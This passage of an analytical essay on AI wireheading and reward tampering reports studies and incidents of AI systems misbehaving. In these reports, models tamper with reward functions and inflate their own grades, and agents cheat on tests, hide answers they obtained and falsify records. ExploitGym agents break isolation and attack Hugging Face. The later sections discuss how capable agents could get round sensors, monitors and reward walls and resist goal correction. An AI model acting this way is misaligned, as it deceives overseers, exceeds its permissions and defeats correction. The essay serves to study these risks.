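Here $r(a)$ is the reward that the action brings and $\bar r$ is the learner's average reward. Suppose the repair robot's average reward is 0.2 and touching its reward wire brings 1. If it touches the wire in one step out of ten, the push to touch it again is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. If it touches the wire in one step out of a million, the push is 100,000 times weaker, and if it never touches the wire, there is no push. AIXI would touch the wire because it can predict the result, but this learner first has to touch it by chance.

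Turner imagines people training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were about rubbish. The robot may later find out what the button does, but its training has given it no reason to press the button. If the robot cares about tidying up, it can also foresee that pressing the button would change its goal, so it would refuse, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents.

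Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not eventually produce systems that care about reward, since evolution selected for passing on genes and did not produce creatures that care mainly about that. Selection for reward also favours everything that reliably comes with reward. If a program earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

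Another objection relies on theorems showing that certain learning algorithms always find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would end up crossing the world to take cocaine. He argues that they do not apply because real learners do not try everything, and one that did would soon kill itself. Cohen and colleagues proved something close to this last point about their agents that explore thoroughly. Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI as it improves.

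### What each side predicts

Critics say the argument covers too few systems. According to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner suspects that what matters is how much of its computation a system uses to search through possible futures while it acts. The more a system searches for plans that score well, the more it resembles AIXI.

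Turner has since given up one of his 2022 arguments, which assumed that a system would have no thoughts about reward early in training, so there would be none to strengthen. That may be true of a robot trained from scratch, but a language model's pretraining data includes text about rewards, graders and misbehaving AI. In the formula, $\pi(a)$ may therefore be well above zero from the start. In a later defence of the essay, Turner considers reward-directed behaviour more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model may imitate the stereotype of a reward-seeking AI.

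He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce what he calls a *reward optimizer*, a system that reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. To prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a case in which a system made that choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without having been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. He adds a separate test of the cause, which would be met if, for example, the same behaviour appeared in a model whose training data contained nothing about AI.

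Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make the weaker prediction that further reinforcement learning will make models more *reward-seeking*. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards. They expect this to increase because working out what the grader rewards is useful in so many tasks. Both predictions could come true, since a model might try to get a high score from its grader in everything it does without ever tampering with the reward signal.

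### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested their proof about reward-wire agents on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. The external score for the summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary.

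The researchers trained the models under three conditions. In the *Control* condition, a model only did the task, and the external score was its reward. In the *Honest* condition, it also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the *Selfgrade* condition, the model's grade for its own answer was the reward. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, one of the policy-gradient methods that Turner's essay covers.

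In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. With external grading, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation*, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. The models were thus very overconfident even when it gained them nothing, and the link to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. Inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but got 75% of the answers right, so a model can inflate its grades while still doing the task.

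This is wireheading, but it doesn't show whether the model intended to raise its reward. A model that sometimes gives itself a high grade gets more reward when it does, and REINFORCE then makes high grades more common. This would happen even if the model did not know that its grade was its reward. The quality of the summary had no effect on the reward, so training did not favor good summaries.

The models also didn't have to discover how to control their reward, because Africa and Ting linked it to the grade they asked the models to give. A test of intent would have to give a trained model Turner's choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, which this experiment did not do. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly. They also warn that disconnecting the grade from the reward may not stop a model from inflating its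 grades if it realises they can influence whether people deploy it.

### Anthropic's experiments on tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models would tamper with their reward without being trained to. They trained the models on a series of tasks that became easier and easier to game. They then gave them a new task in which the models could rewrite their own reward function, and some did.

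Tampering was rare. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a review, puts the rate below 1%, and Turner gives it as 8 out of 33,000 trials. He considers this good evidence for his side, since the models almost always left a clearly broken reward function alone. The review emphasises that neither retraining the models not to game their tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering. It also cautions that the sequence of training tasks was artificial and may have no counterpart in ordinary training. It concludes that this study and a 2025 study of reasoning models that gamed their tasks give a consistent but weak signal.

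A low rate is less reassuring if training continues. The final task was a test, so tampering with it earned no reward. If the same task had been part of training and tampering had earned reward, the policy-gradient formula implies that tampering would have become more common, even from a rate of one attempt in 4,000. Raising the probability above zero is the hard part, and training on the earlier tasks had already done that.

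In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to hack its tasks. Højmark and colleagues report that misaligned behaviour increased on prompts unlike those the model had trained on. They suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. *Inoculation prompting* reduces this spread of bad behaviour by permitting or requesting the hack in the training instructions, so that the model is not disobeying when it uses the hack. However, Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly.

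### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards what the designers want, a model trying to please the grader behaves exactly like one trying to do the job. A model's written reasoning may not show which it is trying to do either. Turner notes that a model that writes about getting a higher reward may just mean doing well, or may be repeating something it read about AI.

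Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round this by changing what a model believes. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and training manuals describing a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader likes $f$ and the other party dislikes it, the measure is

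$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive number means that the model favors the grader over the other party. In early trials, a model that learned only one party's preference often inferred that the others shared it, so the documents have to put the two parties in conflict. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right one each time.

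They then applied it to two *checkpoints* (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, finishing the task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

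The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so its dishonesty did not come from believing that the grader wanted task completion. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it far more honest. This should worry designers, because it suggests that a model's good behaviour may depend on what it thinks earns a high score. The result applies to unfinished versions of one model, and the trend appeared on only some tasks.

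This result doesn't meet Turner's conditions, because breaking the promise completed the task and the model never touched its reward signal. But it weakens his original reason for optimism, because reward-directed behaviour grew during reinforcement learning without anyone trying to teach it.

Højmark and colleagues collect similar signs from other companies' models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

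### Cheating that distorts the measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

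| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. In the examples it gives, the model found out what the scorer checked for and left the scoring itself alone. Most people would call this cheating, but it is not wireheading. The repair robot would be doing the same if it read the test bench's settings and made each pump just good enough to pass. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, since that is easy to catch. It would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

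That worry has some experimental support. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026) reports that when a monitor penalised the hacks it detected, models stopped using those hacks but still learned the ones it missed. A penalty lowers $r(a)$ only for hacks the monitor detects. The paper proposes GRAFT, a method that leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor's warnings to control how the network learns. The aim is to get some benefit from a weak monitor without teaching the model to exploit the monitor's weaknesses.

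### The agents that investigated their scorer

The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

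The agents soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. However, they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would also read their records to see how they had obtained the proof. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the proof. Instead, they spent days working on ways to fool the scorer, replace their targets with easier ones or falsify their records. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained false entries, which were all apparently small trials. By the end of the period METR studied, the agents had found no general way to defeat the scorer.

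METR judges that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. These counts are rough because METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attacking agents ran on, read the records, and did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

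Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's theoretical agent also investigates how its reward is produced before taking control of it. But many of the ExploitGym agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. The theoretical agent would have had no reason to do this, because it cares only about its own reward. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training to work in teams might explain the behaviour. That would fit Turner's view that training strengthens habits rather than creating a single goal of maximising reward.

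### How much of this is wireheading?

| Case | What the system did | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-grading models | Gave themselves high grades, which set their reward | Tampering, through a channel the researchers had opened |
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | Rewrote their reward function in a few trials | Tampering |
| Anthropic's 2025 study | Learned to hack tasks, then misbehaved elsewhere | Exploiting flawed tasks, with wider effects |
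| Late o3 checkpoint | Broke a promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Neither |
| Claude Mythos | Obtained the answers and hid the fact | Exploiting a flawed task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | Extracted hidden tests and answers | Exploiting flawed tasks |
| ExploitGym agents, towards the scorer | Falsified some records and looked for ways to control the grading | Attempted tampering, often after an impossible task |
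| ExploitGym agents, towards Hugging Face | Broke into another company's systems for information | Neither |

The clearest tampering happened in experiments whose designers had put the reward within reach or trained the models towards it. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its detector's markers is a similar case. The ExploitGym agents are the exception, because they looked for a way to control their scorer without anyone leading them to it. Outside such experiments, these studies mostly found ordinary reward hacking.

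None of these systems took control of its reward and kept that control indefinitely, as the robot with the wire would. They had little opportunity to, because a language model typically gets a score when it finishes a task, and then the run ends. The proof that touching the wire yields more reward than doing the task assumes that the wire keeps delivering reward forever.

### Has an AI system destroyed itself by experiment?

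Some of the ExploitGym agents ended their own runs through what METR calls "self-risking experiments". One agent agreed to try something that might permanently crash its machine, hoping to learn how to make the machine reset. It announced the test to the other agents but never reported back, and its record stops soon afterwards. Within minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Several more agents seem to have crashed their machines or lost the ability to run commands while trying out new tools.

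These were fatal experiments, but they differ from AIXI's anvil because the agents in the planned tests knew they might not survive. Many also had little to lose, since they believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. Agents with more to lose could be careful. One dropped its plan to interfere with its scorer after estimating that the attempt had a risk of perhaps more than 20% of making it fail its task and a chance of under 5% of helping. The agents that crashed while testing tools may be more like the repair robot with its power cable, but METR does not establish whether they had foreseen the danger.

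The information also survived, because the other agents could see that the volunteer had gone silent. If a robot working alone in a workshop went silent, no other agent would be there to learn from it. Each experiment also ended only one of the many runs of the model that were happening at the same time. The research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack was undamaged, and OpenAI deactivated it after the incident.

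## Do the safeguards hold when the agent is a better designer than its makers?

The ExploitGym agents searched for days without finding a general way to defeat their scorer. A more capable agent might have found one, and an agent that can improve its own design may keep becoming more capable. Most of the safeguards described so far depend on designers understanding the agent at least as well as it understands itself.

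### Rebuilding itself or building a successor

Suppose the repair robot becomes a better robot engineer than its makers. It might rebuild itself with new motors, a new processor and new planning software. Or the workshop might ask it to design next year's model while it keeps mending pumps in its present form.

A robot that rebuilds itself suffers from its own mistakes, because a botched change deprives it of future repairs. Its sensors may also detect a problem in time. But it can start work whenever it chooses, and nobody else has to approve the result.

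A robot that designs next year's model gets no pain signal if the new machine has a fault, because its sensors are in its own body. It has a reason to be careful only if its goals extend to what the new machine will do. People have more control here, since they can test the new machine beside the old one and decide whether to switch it on.

Language models also pass on goals differently from a robot that rewrites its planner. The robot can leave the code for its goal unchanged, but a new language model gets its goals through training, so they depend on the training data and rewards, whoever chose them. An AI system that wanted its successor to share its goals would face much the same problem as its own makers.

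### Why a capable agent might get past the safeguards

Designers can fit sensors only for dangers they foresee. The robot's makers put a thermometer beside the processor because they knew processors overheat. If the robot installs a processor of its own design that runs cool but fails when it vibrates, the thermometer gives no warning. The robot may know about this danger and add a vibration sensor, but then its safety comes from its own knowledge and not from anything its makers did.

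A capable agent can also treat the sensor as an obstacle to get round. In the earlier calculation, opening the casing was worth 10 more to the robot than working, and a pain of 12 deterred it only while getting round the sensor took effort worth more than 10. Suppose that effort starts at 40 and halves with each upgrade to the robot's skill. After two upgrades it is 10, and after three it is 5, so the robot disables the sensor and opens the casing. The robot doesn't have to practise on the sensor, because it gains the same skill by opening sealed pumps.

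Tyler expects an agent that feels revulsion at changing its own goals to hire someone else to change them. The revulsion applies only to doing it itself, and the agent still has whatever reason it had for wanting the change. A robot that cannot bear to open its own casing can offer to service another robot in return for the same favour. Designers can extend the revulsion to other routes, but only to those someone has thought of. If they add revulsion at hiring others, for example, the robot can leave its casing unlocked near a robot that likes taking things apart.

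His argument would not work if the agent were revolted by the result itself, whoever brought it about. But an agent that rejects every route to having different goals already judges changes by its present goals, so a separate feeling of revulsion adds little.

Walling off the utility function puts the designer between a superintelligent agent and what it is trying to get, which Tyler thinks is rarely a good idea. He assumes that such an agent can inspect and change all its inner workings, so it would understand the wall better than its designers do. If the agent wants a high number and the wall keeps it from that number, breaking through is the most valuable thing it can do. An agent that wants working pumps has little reason to break in, except perhaps to fix a bug, because the code behind the wall helps it get them.

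Barriers between an agent and its reward function have worked on weaker systems. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. Eurisko could change its own rules. Lenat sometimes left it running overnight and found it "dead" in the morning. It had changed how it judged itself, so that making no errors counted as highly as making discoveries, and had then avoided errors by doing nothing. Another time, a new rule searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so it shared the credit for anything that went well. Lenat's remedy was to separate the code for the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify.

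### Yampolskiy's survey of remedies

Yampolskiy examines nine proposed remedies and finds a weakness in each. He expects Lenat's approach of hiding or hardwiring the reward function to work for agents below human level but backfire for those above it. An agent without access to its reward function may be less capable than an unrestricted one, which would give competing developers a reason to remove the restriction. A superintelligent agent would probably break the protection or get someone else to break it. If it realised that its designers had deliberately denied it access, it might try to influence them by any means it could, which would put the people who control access in danger.

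A more lenient version lets the agent edit its reward function but restores the original after a fixed time. The agent can then repeat the edit. If the function resets every 100 steps and the edit takes one step, the agent wireheads 99% of the time.

Utility indifference, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the agent's rewards so that it expects the same total whether or not a particular event happens, such as a change to its goals. Yampolskiy thinks an agent could bypass this through indirect actions or third parties. That objection seems weaker here than against revulsion, because an indifferent agent has no reason to enlist a third party. But it also has no reason to protect its goals from accidents, a weakness it shares with Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent.

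Two of the remedies rely on other agents. Laws, religions and rehabilitation programmes restrain people from taking drugs and gambling. Yampolskiy doubts that outside rules would restrain intelligent machines, but suggests that a network of machines might police its members, since machines that get no share of a stolen reward have no reason to tolerate the theft. The ExploitGym case is discouraging, because many of the roughly 1,200 agents that could observe one another worked together on the scorer. Competition might also weed out wireheads, because a machine that stimulates itself all day will lose to one that works. This protection disappears if one system becomes so powerful that it has no rivals.

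The remaining remedies concern the agent's goals. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that starts with a large pool of possible utility functions and learns which to give more weight. Yampolskiy objects that the agent may learn to value the wrong thing. He approves of Hibbard's aim of tying the goal to the state of the world, but says it is not obvious how. The final remedy is to trust the agent. By the time Yampolskiy wrote, researchers had largely agreed that an agent able to foresee the results of changing itself would choose not to wirehead.

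Yampolskiy's main objection is that no agent can perfectly foresee the effects of changing its reward function. Even an agent that judged such changes with 99% accuracy, which would already be superhuman, would misjudge one in every 100. A superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, so he concludes that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

That last step is too quick. Very few of those decisions would be about the reward function, and the agent can leave the function alone when a change isn't worth the risk. But an agent that is careful by its own standards may still take risks that its designers would not. Suppose each upgrade makes the robot's future repairs 2% more valuable and has a 1% chance of corrupting its goals, after which its original goals get nothing. Each upgrade then multiplies the expected value of its future by

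$$0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$$

The robot therefore accepts every upgrade. After 100 upgrades, the expected value has risen to about 2.65 times its original level, but the chance that the goals are still intact is only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A robot that is a better engineer might cut the risk to 0.01% per upgrade, but if it makes 10,000 upgrades instead of 100, the chance that its goals survive is still about 37%.

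Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading remains unsolved in rational, self-improving agents above a certain level of ability, but he does not say where that level lies. He wrote before the 2016 theorem about realistic agents, which supports the consensus he was criticising. However, the theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and he rejects that assumption.

He also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might decide that its real purpose was to fulfil goals in general, and then switch to an easier goal. This objection is less convincing, because only an agent like Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic one would have a reason to switch.

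### What people did to their own signals

People are the closest thing to a test case. They evolved to feel pain, appetite and pleasure, and later learned to design ways of interfering with all three.

An anaesthetic blocks an accurate warning, because the surgeon's knife does damage tissue. But the surgeon and the patient know something the nerves cannot register, such as that the cut will remove a diseased appendix. Somebody also watches over the patient until the drug wears off and the pain signal returns, whereas Brand's leprosy patients lost that signal permanently.

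Opioids serve people in the same way after an operation, but they can also change what a person pursues. Yampolskiy quotes Hibbard's observation that most people avoid such drugs once they understand how powerfully the drugs alter their judgement of goals. He also cites a 2010 study in which smarter people were more likely to experiment with drugs, and argues that commitment to a goal protects people better than intelligence does. His examples of commitment, Gandhi and Mother Teresa, are thin evidence, but the study counts against the idea that intelligence is enough protection.

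Tomasik points out that the brain circuit that makes sugar taste good is too simple to distinguish sugar from a convincing artificial sweetener. But the person drinking a diet soda knows from the label that it contains no sugar. If they wanted to avoid sugar, they have done so and still enjoyed the taste. Contraception similarly separates the pleasure of sex from having children, usually because the people using it want the one without the other.

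By people's own standards, then, addiction harms them, while anaesthetics, sweeteners and contraception mostly serve them. The answer changes if one asks whether the signals still do what they evolved to do. Anaesthetics still pass, because they help people survive operations, but contraception fails completely, however happy its users are. Tomasik describes people as rebelling against the goals their genes "intended".

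The designers of an artificial agent are in the same position as evolution. Their agent might get around its signals without harming itself, and be satisfied with the result, but stop doing what they built it to do. Even if designers are confident that an agent won't damage itself, they can't conclude that it will still mend pumps.

Evolution can correct such failures, but slowly. Tomasik expects that if drugs were common enough, natural selection would eventually favour organisms that did not find them very rewarding. Human designers can respond much faster, but they may face an agent that finds new routes to reward much faster than people did.

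Wireheads are still a minority among people, and Tyler credits much of this to policing and surveillance. Policing works because the police are about as capable as the people they watch. Tyler also thinks machines built to resist temptation might do a lot better than people, since nobody designed people to resist it.

### When a better machine changes the answer

People also resist wireheading because they care about things other than their own pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give anyone connected to it a perfectly happy but illusory life. To explain why most people would refuse to connect, Tomasik uses a simple utility function in which a parent's own happiness counts fully and each child's counts half.

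Suppose the machine would raise a parent's happiness from 6 to 10, while neglect would lower the happiness of each of two children from 6 to 1. The parent would gain 4 and lose $0.5 \times 5 \times 2 = 5$, so the parent refuses. Now suppose an engineer improves the machine so that it raises the parent's happiness to 12. The gain is now 6 and the loss is still 5, so the parent connects, even though the parent's values have not changed.

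An agent with mixed goals has the same weakness. If the repair robot cares partly about pumps and partly about its own reward, it may leave the reward wire alone because tampering would gain it too little to justify the lost repairs. As it becomes a better engineer, it can tamper more effectively, and the gain may come to outweigh the lost repairs. Designers can limit the damage by setting a low cap on how much reward can count toward the agent's goal, or avoid it by leaving reward out of the goal.

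### The case that a better designer is safer

An agent that is a better engineer foresees more ways it could be harmed, so it needs less pain to avoid them. It can also find dangers that its makers missed, add its own sensors, and test risky ideas on a model first.

However, a better engineer also attempts more ambitious changes. A novice robot might replace a fuse, while an expert might replace its own processor with a type nobody has built. The agent's risk of damaging itself falls only if its ability to predict the effects of its changes improves faster than the changes grow more ambitious, and none of the theorems about self-modification shows whether that will happen.

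Capable agents may also guard their goals better than people do. Tomasik expects them to store their utility functions digitally, with error correction. He would separate the part of the agent that forms beliefs from the part that chooses actions, so that the agent could not choose to believe something because it was pleasant. People have a natural version of this separation. Someone running from a predator can't decide to believe they are relaxing on a beach, because no nerves lead from the brain's control centres to its stored beliefs.

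This separation cannot be permanent in an agent that improves itself, because the agent will eventually try to improve the part that forms its beliefs. Tomasik relies on the agent to evaluate each such change using the parts it has not yet modified. He admits he has heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves, and says this may be more common than his reasoning suggests.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, give a different reason for optimism about agents that maximise reward. Such an agent may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. If so, the most dangerous kind of wirehead would never exist. But this applies only to designs without a self-model, such as AIXI. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent can predict the effects of modifying itself, and it wireheads because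 of those predictions.

The goal-guarding argument, which Omohundro made for capable agents in general, applies to any goal, which is both its strength and its main drawback for designers. An agent that wants a high reward will guard its control of the reward channel as carefully as another agent guards a goal about pumps. Yampolskiy suggests that such an agent might subdue or even kill people because they could interfere. If its reward has no upper limit, it might keep converting matter into memory to store a larger number. He also warns that taking away reward it has already collected could provoke a dangerous defensive reaction, which is a problem for any plan to control it with punishment.

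An agent that guards its goal will also resist correction when that goal is mistaken. If the robot wants green lamps on the test bench when its designers meant working pumps, they can switch it off and correct the goal while it is weaker than they are. Once it is the better engineer, it may have hidden a copy of its goal or persuaded them that the goal is correct. The designers would therefore have to find the mistake while they could still force a correction.

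### What each safeguard needs as ability grows

| Safeguard | What must stay true | Easier or harder? | When an AI designs successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain-like sensors | They cover the harms the agent can now do to itself, and getting round them costs more than it gains | Harder, though the agent may need them less | The AI gets no signal when its successor suffers damage |
| Keeping the reward out of reach | The agent can't reach the reward by itself or through anyone else | Harder | It fails if the AI writes the code that scores its successor |
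| Goals about the world | The goal still describes what people want as the agent's picture of the world changes | Guarding the goal gets easier, but correcting it gets harder | Training has to reproduce the goal in a new system |
| Checking changes | The checker recognises harmful changes, and the agent can't influence the checker | Harder for tests, while proofs stay easy to check if the axioms are true | People can hold back a release, but may have less time for each one |

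A more capable agent with a goal about the world can form a better idea of what a working pump is, so it is less likely to confuse the pump with the lamp. But it is also better at finding unexpected ways to satisfy a badly worded goal. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a very powerful machine whose designers tell it to satisfy human desires. Because people's desires conflict, the machine might rewire their brains until all they want is to lie quietly on the ground, instead of building a world that suits everyone. The machine would be pursuing a goal about the world and would not have wireheaded itself, but it would have done something very similar to everyone else.

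In a 1984 passage quoted by Muehlhauser and Helm, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that the wider the range of methods people leave to a servant, the more they expose themselves to accidents. The instruction "make sure the pumps work" leaves an expert repair robot many more possible misreadings than a clumsy one, which has only a few, most of them harmless.

Whether a check works depends on the checker's ability as well as the agent's. A proof checker can be simple, however clever the system that found the proof, because it only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. But somebody still has to describe what the hardware does, which is harder when the agent designs hardware that nobody else understands. Testing demands more of the checker, because a human tester may miss a danger, just as Cohen and colleagues' mentor may not recognise a dangerous plan when the agent proposes it.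 Designers could use another capable AI as the tester, but they would need a reason to trust it, and the Löbian obstacle makes it hard for a reasoner to get a guarantee about a system that reasons as well as it does.

### How near is this?

Current systems don't rebuild themselves the way the robot might. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, edited the code around a fixed language model. But AI systems that help build their successors are already common inside AI companies.

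Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, it did at least large parts of the task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

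These figures call for some caution. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and described it as a prototype. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. A company might classify work as "led" by AI even when a supervisor made the only important decision.

At Anthropic, humans supervise the agents' work, but other AI systems do nearly all the checking. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. Raj reports that an automatic monitor examined all their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the billion decisions that Anthropic analysed in August. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those went to people.

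Later figures measure different things. Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* adds that the company increasingly uses Claude to process training data and to automate evaluations and safety audits. These uses matter more for the safeguards than the amount of code Claude writes, because they give the current model a part in testing the next one.

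The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributes most of the present speed-up to AI. Staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, which is hard to reconcile with progress only about twice as fast. They may be overestimating the benefit, or the tasks that Claude speeds up may not be the ones that limit progress.

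The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the argument. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details might help others go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make, on its own, the most important contributions to training a model.

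Anthropic had set a threshold for this kind of acceleration and planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring by the time it was met. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already reached the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic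 based this announcement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

According to 80,000 Hours, if each model helps to produce the next one sooner, people have less time to check a model before it starts work on its successor. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a compulsory delay before new models can do that work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, reports that Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier away from research on future models for 14 days. Amodei wants the US Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He wrote that AI cannot yet build its successor without human help but may be able to in the near future.

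A delay restores some of the lost time, but its benefits depend on rivals delaying too. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker that the plan depends entirely on a trustworthy regulator and would let established companies shut out new ones.

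Anthropic's 14-day rule also exempts safety work, so a new model may start that work immediately. This makes sense if the model is trustworthy, because safety research needs the help. But safety work may be the worst place for a model with a hidden fault, because the model could write the tests that its successor has to pass.
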